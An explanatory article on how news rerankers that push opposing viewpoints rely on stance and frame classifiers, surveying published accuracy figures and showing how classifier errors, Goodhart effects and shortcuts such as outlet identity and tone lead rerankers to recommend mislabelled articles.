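# How news rerankers that optimize stance and framing scores select misclassified articles

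## How a news ranking is steered towards opposing viewpoints

A news recommender is software that picks which articles a site or app shows each reader, and in what order. Most recommenders estimate what a reader will want next from the articles that reader has clicked on before, which tends to produce more of the same. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built recommenders that also aim to show readers articles from the other side of an issue. They usually do this with a reranker, a step that reorders the list the recommender has already made.

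A reranker can move opposing articles up only if they are labelled as opposing. Labelling every new article by hand would be slow and expensive, so the labels come from a viewpoint classifier, a model trained on human-labelled examples to assign a stance, frame or political leaning to new text. The classifier makes mistakes, so a reranker that relies on its labels chooses some articles because they are mislabelled. A list can then look balanced according to the labels while containing little that argues against readers' views.

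Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, use four models of democracy from the legal scholar Natali Helberger. In the deliberative model, citizens need to encounter competing positions on equal terms so that they can debate them. Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Same, Same, but Different*, worry that readers of personalized news often do not know an opposing point of view exists.

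### One article's route to the reader

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre. A newspaper runs an opinion piece by a shopkeeper who thinks the charge will empty the high street. A news recommender may or may not show the piece to a reader who has so far clicked on articles that support the charge.

The system first retrieves a subset of articles from a large store and ranks only those, so if the shopkeeper's piece isn't retrieved, no later step can bring it back. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) describe this in *D-RDW* as a limitation of reranking in general. But retrieval can have its own diversity setting. The system in *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) has parameters that trade personalization against variety at this stage.

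Each candidate then gets a relevance score, the system's estimate of how likely the reader is to want it. A neural recommender turns every text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, score a candidate by its average similarity to the $N$ articles the reader clicked before:

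$$s_{\mathrm{CR}}=\frac{e\cdot h_1+e\cdot h_2+\dots+e\cdot h_N}{N}$$

Here $e$ is the candidate's embedding, $h_1$ to $h_N$ are the embeddings of the clicked articles, and each dot product grows as its two embeddings point in more similar directions. The reader follows city politics, so the shopkeeper's piece scores reasonably well.

The classifier takes an article's text and returns a probability for each label, say 0.10 for supportive, 0.25 for neutral and 0.65 for oppositional. The most probable label becomes the article's label. A reranker may use only that label, or it may use the 0.65 as a viewpoint score. Dattawad and colleagues label frames the same way. Their classifier assigns probabilities to 15 frames and they keep the most probable one, which matched the human label on 67% of test articles.

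An article labeled "oppositional" presents an opposing view only to a reader who supports the charge. The system therefore also has to infer the reader's stance, for instance from their click history. If it gets that stance wrong, the recommendation fails even when the article is labeled correctly.

The reranker then combines relevance with viewpoint, and the page displays the top of the new list, which may be only a few articles. Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, tested their reranker on Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, with three recommendations below each article. One mislabelled article would take up a third of those recommendations.

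### Stance and frame

Stance is the position an article takes towards a stated issue, usually supportive, neutral or oppositional. The shopkeeper's stance on the city charge is oppositional. A frame is the angle from which an article presents the issue, and researchers define it in two main ways.

One definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who describes it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them stand out. He says a frame can do four things, which Mulder and colleagues illustrate with the coronavirus. It can define a problem (a second wave is coming), identify a cause (the government's policy), make a moral judgement (the response came too late) and recommend a treatment (measures that take effect at a set level of spread).

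Mulder and colleagues measured each of these functions indirectly. For problem definition, they applied a topic model, which describes a text as a mixture of themes, to the title and opening paragraphs, where opinion writers tend to define their problem. For causes, they used a commercial text classifier to sort the body paragraphs into subject categories, and for moral judgement they used the sentiment of the same paragraphs. For treatments, they used hand-written rules to pick out sentences near the end that make suggestions. None of these methods directly tests which side the author takes.

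The other way is a fixed list. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, had student annotators apply 15 broad categories, designed to fit any policy issue, to thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. For the invented city charge the categories might come out like this:

| Frame | What it covers | An article on the city charge |
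|---|---|---|
| Economic | costs, benefits, money | Shops near the boundary expect to lose trade |
| Capacity and resources | whether there is enough of something | Too few buses for the drivers who switch |
| Morality | religious or ethical implications | A bishop on the duty not to foul others' air |
| Fairness and equality | how rights and burdens fall | Night cleaners pay the same as bankers |
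| Legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence | rights and legal authority | Whether the city has the power to charge |
| Policy prescription and evaluation | specific policies | The charge compared with a parking levy |
| Crime and punishment | laws and their enforcement | Fines for drivers who hide their plates |
| Security and defense | threats to people or the nation | Police want the charge's cameras for counter-terrorism |
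| Health and safety | health care, sanitation, public safety | Asthma along the ring road |
| Quality of life | happiness and well-being | Quieter streets, longer school runs |
| Cultural identity | traditions and customs | A car-building town leaves its cars at home |
| Public opinion | polls and attitudes | Residents split down the middle |
| Political | politicians, lobbying, elections | The mayor stakes her re-election on it |
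| External regulation and reputation | foreign policy, standing abroad | Foreign embassies refuse to pay |
| Other | any coherent angle left over | A history of the old toll gates |

Annotators could mark several frames in an article and then chose one primary frame for the whole article. The average annotator found between 2.0 and 3.7 frames per article, so a system that stores only the primary frame loses much of the framing they marked.

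Either side can use most of these angles. The shopkeeper frames the charge economically, and so does a transport economist who thinks it will pay for itself. Card and colleagues make the same observation about same-sex marriage, which both advocates and opponents may try to turn into an issue of politics, law or ethics. A list with five different frames can therefore contain no opposing article, and a list with a single frame can contain both sides. Frame diversity is worth having, but selecting opposing articles requires a stance label or something close to it.

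### Three forms of the objective

The simplest reranker adds a weighted viewpoint score to relevance. If $r(a)$ is the relevance of article $a$ and $v(a)$ its viewpoint score, the reranker sorts by

$$r(a)+w\,v(a)$$

and a larger $w$ pushes opposing articles further up. Iana, Glavaš and Paulheim (2023), in *Train Once, Use Flexibly*, built a recommender around sums of this kind, so that an operator can change a weight at the moment of ranking without retraining the model. Dattawad and colleagues put frames into that design:

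$$s_{\mathrm{final}}=s_{\mathrm{CR}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{frame}}\,s_{\mathrm{frame}}$$

The term $s_{\mathrm{frame}}$ measures how much the candidate's framing resembles that of the reader's past articles. It comes from a second encoder trained to place articles with the same frame label close together, so labelling errors affect it too. Both terms are put onto a common scale first, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{frame}}$ runs from −1 to 1, with negative values penalizing resemblance. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{frame}}=-0.5$, a shopkeeper's piece with relevance 0.4 and frame similarity −1.2 scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. It ranks above a more familiar article with relevance 0.9 and frame similarity 0.8, which scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

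A different approach fixes the mix of labels in advance and then fills it, as an editor might ask for five oppositional articles in every ten. Li and colleagues give a worked case with 20 slots, of which 15 must go to political articles and 10 to articles with positive sentiment. Let $x_i$ be 1 if article $i$ makes the list and 0 if not, and let $P_i$ and $S_i$ be 1 for political and for positive articles. The algorithm looks for

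$$\max\sum_i c_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=20,\;\;\sum_i P_i x_i=15,\;\;\sum_i S_i x_i=10$$

where $c_i$ is whatever the operator wants more of, such as recency or predicted interest. If the candidates cannot meet the quotas, the algorithm lowers the target size one article at a time until they can, and random articles take the empty slots.

In their experiment on Danish news, Li and colleagues used the political parties an article mentions as a proxy for its viewpoint. They reserved 15% of the list each for articles naming government parties, opposition parties, both, and independent or foreign parties, and 40% for articles naming no party. In a list of 20, that is 3 articles from each of the first four groups and 8 from the last. Their own system applies these targets inside the recommender, but they also gave the same targets to conventional rerankers. The proxy is loose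 because an article that names an opposition party may praise it, attack it or merely report how it voted.

The remaining form maximizes differences within the list. Its standard version is Maximal Marginal Relevance, which builds the list one article at a time. In the notation of Tintarev and colleagues, $R$ is the set of relevant articles, $S$ the set already chosen, and the next article is

$$\underset{D_i\in R\setminus S}{\arg\max}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Rel}(D_i)-(1-\lambda)\max_{D_j\in S}\big(1-\mathrm{Div}(D_i,D_j)\big)\Big]$$

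$\mathrm{Rel}$ is relevance and $\mathrm{Div}$ is the measured difference between two articles, so the subtracted part is a penalty for resembling an article already on the list. The weight on relevance, $\lambda$, ranges from 0, where only difference counts, to 1, where only relevance does. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the frame formula. For example, if the list already holds one article in favour of the charge, candidate B might have relevance 0.8 and differ from that article by 0.1, while candidate C has relevance 0.6 and differs by 0.9. At $\lambda=0.75$, the default in Tintarev and colleagues' system, B scores 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375 and C scores 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.425, so C is added next. Mulder and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 for their live test, so relevance affected only the initial match on topic.

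The formula does not include the reader's position. It spreads the list out over whatever $\mathrm{Div}$ measures. Tintarev and colleagues used a weighted sum of seven features, in which emotional tone had the highest weight, followed by how confident the author sounds and how heavy the subject is.

### Scoring the finished list

To evaluate a list, researchers often compare its mix of labels with the mix in some context, which may be the pool of available articles, the reader's history or other readers' lists. Vrijenhoek and colleagues do this with a family of measures under the name RADio:

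$$D^{*}_{f}(P,Q)=\sum_{x}Q^{*}(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P^{*}(x)}{Q^{*}(x)}\right)$$

The sum runs over the labels $x$. $P^{*}(x)$ is the share of label $x$ in the context and $Q^{*}(x)$ its share in the list, where the article at rank $k$ counts with weight $1/k$ because readers pay less attention further down. For $f$ they prefer the Jensen–Shannon form,

$$f(t)=\tfrac12\Big[(t+1)\log_2\tfrac{2}{t+1}+t\log_2 t\Big],$$

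and they take the square root of the result, so that 0 means identical mixes and 1 means no overlap.

Suppose the pool is 50% supportive, 30% neutral and 20% oppositional. A list of three articles, ordered supportive, neutral, oppositional, has weighted shares of 55%, 27% and 18%, and diverges from the pool by about 0.04. Reordering the list to oppositional, supportive, neutral raises the divergence to about 0.31. Whether the higher divergence is an improvement depends on the theory of democracy behind the ranking. The list should mirror the pool under the participatory model and give each stance an equal share under the deliberative model.

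When a classifier supplies the labels, $P$ and $Q$ are both calculated from its predictions. In Vrijenhoek and colleagues' demonstration, only the topic categories came with the data. They used automatic tools to produce everything else, including the names of politicians and parties used to indicate viewpoint, and they call this pipeline an imperfect approximation. If the top article in the example is actually a neutral report that the classifier mislabelled, the divergence is still 0.31.

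### Counting what the reader actually gets

Judging a list by what readers get requires a standard independent of the classifier. A genuine opposing article is one that informed people would judge to argue against the reader's position. Such people will not always agree. Card and colleagues show a Denver Post editorial in which two annotators marked the same economic passages but assigned the opening paragraph to different frames. Still, informed people's judgement is what the classifier is meant to predict, and it is the best standard available.

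An article labelled as opposing that is not a genuine opposing article is a false positive. The base rate is the share of genuine opposing articles in the candidate pool, and precision among displayed articles is the share of those shown as opposing that really are:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{genuine opposing articles shown as opposing}}{\text{all articles shown as opposing}}$$

If 10 of 100 candidate articles actually oppose the reader's view, the base rate is 10%. If the reranker shows five articles as opposing and three of them actually are, precision is 60% and the list has two false positives. A measure of label diversity counts all five as opposing. Precision also differs from the classifier's accuracy, which averages over every article in a test set, including the many that no reranker would pick.

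### Goodhart's law

The gap between labels and genuine opposition is a case of Goodhart's law, which now broadly means that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once it is optimized. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

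In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some error, so picking high values of the measure also picks high errors. Part of the highest opposing score in the pool is therefore probably the classifier's overestimate.

In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but its extreme values occur in unusual cases where it may not. For example, a classifier trained on routine news reports might give its highest opposing score to a satirical column whose author favours the charge.

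In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure to achieve a goal, but this fails because the measure does not cause the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other aims exploits the measure. For example, a publisher who notices that articles labelled oppositional get more prominent slots could add a few angry quotations to neutral news agency copy to gain readers.

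Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear roughly in order as optimization increases, with the regressional one first and the adversarial one last. The regressional variant needs only a classifier with some error and a reranker that selects on its output, so it can occur without bad actors or unusual articles.

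## How often stance and frame classifiers mislabel news articles

In published tests on whole news articles, the best systems mislabel the stance of about a quarter of Korean articles and almost two-fifths of German ones. Frame classifiers do about as badly on news that differs from their training data.

### Why an article is harder than a tweet

Researchers developed most stance classifiers on short texts such as tweets. A tweet about the city charge might be one sentence giving one person's opinion, while a news article on it can run to a thousand words, and its writer usually tries not to take sides openly. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, point out that reporters who avoid open judgements can still convey a stance through whom they quote, what they emphasize and the words they choose.

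A balanced article quotes people on both sides, so it contains strongly opposing sentences even if it leans in favour. The Korean articles that Lee, Choi and colleagues collected contain 7.6 direct quotations on average, and one contains 39. One of their examples covers South Korea's ban on dog meat. The headline reports that animal rights groups welcome the law. The opening paragraph repeats this but also quotes the dog meat trade's complaint that the law deprives 10 million citizens of their right to food. The last paragraph mentions the trade's earlier threat to release 2 million dogs in Seoul. The annotators labelled the headline, the opening and the whole article supportive, and the ending neutral. A classifier that gave most weight to the complaint could easily label the article oppositional.

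The headline alone is often not enough to classify an article's stance. Annotators labelled 49.6% of headlines and 52.7% of opening paragraphs neutral, but only 33.7% of whole articles, so many articles that take a side start out neutral. The stance of quotations is only weakly associated with the article's stance, at about 0.3 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, compared with about 0.7 for the headline, opening and ending.

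Frames are just as unevenly distributed within a text. For *Clash of the models* (2026), human coders looked for five common news frames in 2,959 paragraphs from web pages about a pension initiative and an environmental one, and found none in 68.3% of the paragraphs.

People also often mislabel an article's stance when they see only part of it. Lee, Han and Park (2026), in *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation*, showed 200 Korean adults the headline and first two or three sentences of news articles and asked whether each article was supportive, neutral or oppositional. With text alone, participants were right about 31% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels. The test used only nine articles, but it suggests that people checking a classifier's labels need to read the whole article.

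### Accuracy on Korean articles

Lee, Choi and colleagues built K-News-Stance, a dataset of 2,000 articles that 31 Korean outlets published between June 2022 and June 2024, each about one of 47 national issues. Two trained annotators labelled every article, and the three stances are about equally common. The researchers used 24 issues for training and the other 23, with 1,001 articles, for testing. News sites likewise need labels for articles on issues that hadn't come up when developers trained the classifier.

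RoBERTa, an older language model that the researchers trained on the labelled articles, classified 59.4% of the test articles correctly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, classified 63.6% correctly with instructions alone and 66.1% when the instructions also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

In the paper's own method, a small model first assigns a stance to the headline, the opening paragraph, the last paragraph and each quotation. The system inserts these labels into the text, and a large model reads the annotated article and chooses the overall stance. This raised accuracy to 67.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the large model and a prompt that used step-by-step reasoning and six worked examples.

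The researchers also tested the method with the annotators' own labels for the parts, which simulates a perfect first step, and the best result was 83.7%. The difference between 67.8% and 83.7% overstates what better labels for the parts would bring, because the two results come from different language models. EXAONE, a small Korean model, scored the 83.7%, but it reached at most 60.1% with realistic labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 67.8% to 77.7% with the same prompt. The same two people labelled both the parts and the whole articles, so their labels for the parts may partly reflect their judgement of the whole article.

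Even with perfect labels for the parts, the best system mislabelled about one article in six. Lee, Choi and colleagues found that many of these errors were in articles with conflicting quotations. The large model had the correct stance for each quotation but still mislabelled the article.

### Which articles the classifier gets wrong

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but different errors affect a reranker differently. The test set had 323 supportive articles. Without the labels for the parts, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 128 of them neutral and 48 oppositional, and recognized only 147 (46%) as supportive.

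For a reader who opposes the policy, those supportive articles are the ones that oppose the reader's view, and a reranker using these labels would miss more than half of them. For a reader who supports the policy, the 48 articles labelled oppositional would be false positives, since they argue for what the reader already believes.

Adding labels for the parts of each article improved classification of all three stances, but supportive articles remained the hardest to classify. The most common cause of error was that the system classified favourable descriptions as neutral reporting. One article described the benefits of politician Han Dong-hoon's proposal to cut the number of seats in the National Assembly to 250. The annotators considered the article supportive, but the small model did not detect the support in its individual parts.

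Accuracy also depends on the type of article. The same method correctly classified 78% of the 100 opinion pieces in the test set, but only 66.7% of the 901 analysis pieces, which add context and interpretation to the facts. Opinion writers usually state their position more openly. A site that reranks only its opinion section can therefore expect a lower error rate than one that reranks everything.

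Lee, Choi and colleagues left plain news reports out of K-News-Stance because such reports are less likely to express an opinion, but a real candidate pool has many of them. The 67.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier would assign a side to a plain report that takes none.

### German articles and newer models

Lee, Choi and colleagues repeated their test on CheeSE, a set of Swiss news articles in German, each paired with a debate question. They dropped 1,931 of the 3,693 articles because annotators had labelled them unclear or unrelated to the question. A working recommender would first have to recognize such articles, and its mistakes at that step would add to the errors measured in the test.

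Of the remaining 1,762 articles, 774 discuss the question without taking a side, 702 are in favour and 286 are against, according to *Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems* (Alam, Iana and colleagues, 2022). A program that labelled every article neutral would be right 44% of the time. The best result on CheeSE in 2025 was 61.4%.

In 2026, Lee, Han and Park ran both tests again with newer models. For the Korean test they used only the 1,816 articles published with a photograph, so the Korean results from the two years aren't exactly comparable. The German results probably are, because the scores for the older trained models are identical in both papers.

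| System | Year of test | Korean articles | German articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled articles | 2025 | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructions only | 2025 | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with labels for the parts | 2025 | 67.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructions only | 2026 | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 2026 | 65.3% | 58.4% |
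| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 2026 | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a generated picture | 2026 | 74.6% | 61.8% |

The last row is the method that Lee, Han and Park propose. A language model reads the article and describes a picture that would express its slant. For a sympathetic article about a labour bill, for example, the picture shows rusty chains breaking off a worker's wrists and leaves out flames or damaged factories. An image generator draws the picture, and Gemini 3 Flash chooses a stance based on both the article and the picture. Much of the improvement remains without the picture. Gemini 3 Flash got 73% of the Korean articles right when it received the description as text.

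The best system's error rate on the Korean articles fell from about 32% to about 25% in a year. On the German articles it fell only from 38.6% to 38.2%, but the newer system performed more evenly across the three stances. The average F1 score, which counts each stance equally and penalizes both missed articles and wrongly added ones, rose from 0.58 to 0.62.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst on supportive articles, but Gemini 3 Flash does worst on neutral ones. With instructions only, Gemini 3 Flash has an F1 score of 0.78 for oppositional Korean articles, 0.71 for supportive ones and 0.66 for neutral ones. Adding the generated picture raised the oppositional and supportive scores and slightly lowered the neutral one. Two of the three newer models tested are the lighter versions in their families, and a larger model might do better.

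These figures all come from articles that people labelled by hand, whereas studies of recommenders often use labels that nobody has checked. Alam and colleagues needed stance labels for 4,557 German articles about refugees and migration. They decided not to train their classifier on CheeSE because its labels are so unevenly distributed, and used another collection whose texts are all either in favour or against. The classifier therefore had to label every article, including any neutral report, as one or the other. They left a human check of the labels to future work, so nobody knows how many are wrong.

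### Frames outside the classifier's home corpus

Dattawad and colleagues used a frame classifier trained on the American articles in the Media Frames Corpus. It matched the human label on 67% of test articles from that corpus. Always choosing the most common frame would have matched 21%.

Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) also tested the classifier on Brazilian news in *Generalizability of Media Frames*. Two annotators labeled 300 Portuguese-language articles from the politics and economics sections of the news portal G1. The classifier's accuracy fell to 53%, compared with 23% for always choosing the most common frame. The scoring was lenient, because the annotators sometimes chose different frames and the researchers counted the classifier as correct if it matched either of them.

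The classifier did especially badly on frames that are rare or hard to define, such as Quality of Life, Morality, and Fairness and Equality, according to Dattawad and colleagues. It was trained on more than 20,000 American articles about only a few issues, such as immigration, smoking and gun control. None of these articles resembles one about Brazilian welfare payments.

A general-purpose model avoids part of this problem because it doesn't learn from one particular corpus. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the annotation guidelines in its prompt and no training on labelled articles, reached 59% on the Brazilian articles but only 46% on the American ones, well below the trained classifier. There appears to be no published test of 2026 language models on the frames of whole articles. *Clash of the models*, from 2026, compares variants of BERT, a type of model from 2018, and tests them on single paragraphs.

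### The frames it assigned to two news collections

Dattawad and colleagues ran their classifier on 65,305 articles from the same Brazilian portal and 20,738 from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* before reranking them. The table shows the shares of some of the frames the classifier assigned.

| Frame | Brazilian articles (in Portuguese) | Danish articles |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 9.7% | 33.5% |
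| Fairness and Equality | 2.9% | 17.3% |
| Quality of Life | 27.5% | 2.6% |
| These three together | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Capacity and Resources | 20.1% | 0.6% |
| Political | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Other | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More than half of the Danish articles and two-fifths of the Brazilian ones have a frame on which the classifier did especially badly in the Brazilian test, which suggests that many of the labels are wrong.

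The annotators also chose frames in different proportions from the classifier. In their 300 Brazilian articles, they chose Quality of Life and Capacity and Resources fewer than 20 times each, which is under 7%. The classifier assigned these two frames to almost half of the larger Brazilian collection. Political was one of the annotators' most common choices, but the classifier assigned it to 1% of the larger collection. The portal files about 4% of its articles under politics.

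The Other row is the most suspicious. Daffara and colleagues told their annotators to use this label for articles that fit none of the policy frames, such as celebrity news or a report that President Lula would not move house before his inauguration. The annotators used it for about 13% of the articles. The classifier assigned it to almost none, although about a third of the Danish articles are sport or entertainment. The classifier must therefore have assigned policy frames such as Morality to match reports and celebrity gossip.

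None of this shows how many labels are wrong. Nobody has published hand-made frame labels for the Danish articles, and *Ekstra Bladet* is a tabloid that may well moralize more than most papers. The annotators' Brazilian sample came from two sections of the portal, while the larger collection covers crime, local news and much else. Daffara and colleagues found that the topics in their sample were representative of the whole portal, which makes the comparison more reasonable, but they didn't compare frames. Shares also can't show which articles are mislabeled. If a classifier swapped the labels of ten moral and ten economic articles, twenty labels would be wrong but the shares would stay the same.

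A hand-labelled random sample of a few hundred Danish articles would largely settle how often the classifiers mislabel Danish news. Without one, it is unclear whether a reranker that spreads these labels more evenly gives readers a wider range of frames or only more varied labelling errors.

### Wrong labels and disputed labels

Some of the classifier's apparent errors concern articles on which careful readers disagree. To measure disagreement, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

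$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often the annotators actually disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if they assigned labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Annotator agreement (alpha) for K-News-Stance was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on whether annotators labelled whole articles or particular parts. If the three labels were equally common, two annotators who guessed would disagree two-thirds of the time. An alpha of 0.84 would then mean that the actual annotators disagreed about 11% of the time (0.16 × 67%), and an alpha of 0.68 would mean about 21%. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the classifier's accuracy is measured against the settled labels.

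The best system in the 2026 test differs from the settled label on about 25% of Korean articles. Even if it mislabeled every article on which the two annotators disagreed, its errors on articles where they agreed would still make up between 4% and 15% of all articles. The real share is probably higher, because the system must get some of the disputed articles right.

The two kinds of error affect readers differently. If the annotators agreed that an article supports the city charge and the classifier labels it oppositional, hardly any reader will find an opposing argument in it. If the annotators were split, some readers would see the article as opposing the charge and others wouldn't, so it's unclear whether to count it as an opposing article.

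Annotators seem to disagree mostly about whether a text takes a side, and less often about which side it takes. *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions* (Draws, Inel and colleagues, 2022) cites a stance dataset in which agreement (alpha) was 0.81 with two labels and 0.60 with three. If this also holds for news articles, many of the 128 supportive Korean articles that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled neutral may be debatable, but most of the 48 it labelled oppositional are probably clear mistakes.

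Annotators agree less on some frames than on others. Draws and colleagues also cite a study of 156 political news articles in which alpha was 0.58 for economic consequences and 0.21 for morality. Daffara and colleagues got 0.78 for the main frame of each article, higher than any score for the American corpus. Discussing difficult cases after each round helped their annotators agree, but the annotators also tended to fall back on general frames.

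One disagreement in the Brazilian sample was a misreading. The article was about an increase in *bolsas*, which here meant scholarships. The annotator from Portugal took the word to mean the stock exchange and chose Economic. Her Brazilian colleague knew that access to scholarships is a major issue in Brazil and chose Policy Prescription and Evaluation. Other articles have no single right label. A report on welfare payments for young children can fit both Fairness and Equality and Quality of Life. The researchers accepted either annotator's label, so the classifier would have been scored as correct if it had labeled the scholarship article Economic.

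Daffara and colleagues compared GPT-4o's accuracy on each frame in the American corpus with how well the human annotators had agreed on that frame. The model tended to do worse on frames where the annotators had agreed less, even though it hadn't been trained on the annotators' labels. The researchers concluded that some of the frames are too vaguely defined. If so, a better model would still mislabel articles with these frames until someone defines them more clearly.

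## Surface features that classifiers use in place of viewpoint

Some classifier errors follow a pattern because the classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training articles but isn't the viewpoint itself. One example is the house style of a newspaper that usually opposes the city charge.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 articles about the charge, 500 from each of two papers. Of the *Courier*'s articles, 450 oppose the charge and 50 support it, and the *Herald*'s counts are reversed. Training reduces errors on these articles, whether or not the classifier follows the argument. Telling the two papers apart is easier than following the argument, and labelling each article with its paper's majority position is already 90% accurate. The usual test doesn't reveal the problem because it uses a random sample of articles from the same two papers, where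 the shortcut works just as well.

The classifier then mislabels only the articles that depart from their paper's usual line. It labels the 50 *Courier* articles in favour of the charge as oppositional, so a reranker would show them to supporters of the charge as opposing views. For articles from a third paper, the classifier may do no better than guessing.

### The publisher

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) tested for this shortcut in *We Can Detect Your Bias*. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets through AllSides, a website that rates news articles as left, center or right, and removed the names of outlets and authors from the texts. They tested on the same 1,200 articles each time, 100 from each of 12 outlets, but used two versions of the training set: one included other articles from those 12 outlets, as an ordinary random split would, and the other included none.

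BERT rated 79.8% of the test articles correctly in the first version and 36.8% in the second. Always choosing the most common rating would have given 41.7%. BERT could also identify which of the 73 outlets had published an article, with 80% accuracy. Only 3.1% of the articles had a different rating from their outlet, so a program that recognized the outlet for 80% of articles and repeated that outlet's rating would get about 78% right. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different articles, but it suggests that recognizing outlets could explain almost all of BERT's success in the first version.

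Baly and colleagues tried two ways to remove the shortcut. One adds a second classifier that tries to name the outlet from the first classifier's internal representation of the article. Training then looks for a representation that makes the rating easy to predict and the outlet hard to predict, by minimizing

$$\sum_i L^{\,i}_{\text{rating}}-\lambda\sum_i L^{\,i}_{\text{outlet}}$$

where the two terms are the errors on the rating and on the outlet, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second one counts. This raised BERT's accuracy on unseen outlets from 36.8% to 46.2%.

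The other method worked better, at 51.4%. It uses sets of three articles on the same topic: a starting article $a$, an article $p$ with the same rating from a different outlet, and an article $n$ with a different rating from the same outlet as $a$. Before the main training, the system reduces

$$\max\big(D(a,p)-D(a,n)+\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two representations and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. A left-leaning article thus moves closer to left-leaning articles elsewhere than to a right-leaning one from its own outlet. The method needs outlets that publish more than one leaning. In every set of three, either $a$ or $n$ must differ from the outlet's own rating, and only 1,080 articles in the whole dataset do.

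The best result on unseen outlets, 72.0%, also used the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers. The profiles alone, without the article text, gave 62.7%, so much of the improvement again comes from knowing the outlet. Two articles from the same outlet that argue opposite sides get the same follower information.

*Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (Kamal, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller drop on 37,554 articles from 389 outlets. BERT's accuracy fell from 74.9% on a random split to 51.6% on unseen outlets. Adding the outlets' Wikipedia pages, which again provide information about the publisher, raised it to 68.5%.

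Language models can also rely on an outlet's name, because they have already learned the reputations of well-known outlets. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked GPT-4o to classify items as liberal, neutral or conservative. On AllSides articles, it was right 50% of the time when given only the headline and 88% when given only the outlet's name. Adding the headline to the outlet's name lowered its accuracy to 74%.

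Adding the channel's name also changed some of GPT-4o's labels for YouTube videos. The title "The yule log Christmas tradition" went from neutral to conservative when the model was told that the video came from Fox News. So did a Fox News item about an actor who attacked cryptocurrency at a Senate hearing. Channel names did raise accuracy overall, for example from 54% to 70% for liberal political news. However, the reference labels are based on the politics of the people who shared the videos on Twitter, so they may also partly reflect the channel's audience.

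Items that depart from their outlet's politics are harder to classify. In the YouTube set, 21 liberal or neutral videos came from conservative channels. GPT-4o classified 45% of them correctly from the title alone and none when it also had the channel's name. Among 40 neutral or conservative videos from liberal channels, its accuracy was 63% with the title alone and 66% with the channel's name added. Both samples are small, and newer models may weigh the outlet differently.

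The outlet is often reasonable evidence of an article's viewpoint, and human readers use it too, but it cannot distinguish between two articles from the same outlet. If a conservative paper that has campaigned against the city charge prints a guest column in favour of it, a reranker that relies on the outlet would recommend the column to supporters of the charge as an opposing view. It might also recommend articles from the paper that take no position on the charge.

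### Tone

An angry article can express a view the reader already holds. A columnist who supports the charge might write furiously about exhaust fumes, selfish drivers and a council that has wasted ten years. If the classifier treats negative tone as opposition, a reranker meant to show readers opposing views would show this column to supporters of the charge. The classifier might also label a cheerful piece about how well the city managed without any charge as supportive, and the reranker would then not show it to them.

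Language models have shown this tendency on short texts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, sorted texts from three stance datasets into positive, neutral and negative ones and tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. The models tended to label positive texts as support and negative ones as opposition, even when this was wrong. To measure the effect, the researchers calculated the recall $R_i$ for each stance within each sentiment group, which is the share of texts with stance $i$ that the model recognizes. They then took the standard deviation over the $K$ stances:

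$$\mathrm{RStd}=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2}$$

Suppose that, among texts with negative sentiment, a model recognizes 90% of the opposing texts, 60% of the neutral ones and 30% of the supportive ones. The standard deviation of these three rates is about 24 points, and it would be 0 if the model recognized all three stances equally well. With plain instructions, GPT-3.5's standard deviation, averaged over the three sentiment groups, was between 24 and 29 points, depending on the dataset.

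Telling the models that sentiment is misleading didn't reliably help. In six comparisons (two models on three datasets), the measure fell twice and rose four times. The models date from 2023 or earlier and the tests used short texts, so the size of the effect in current models on whole news articles is unknown.

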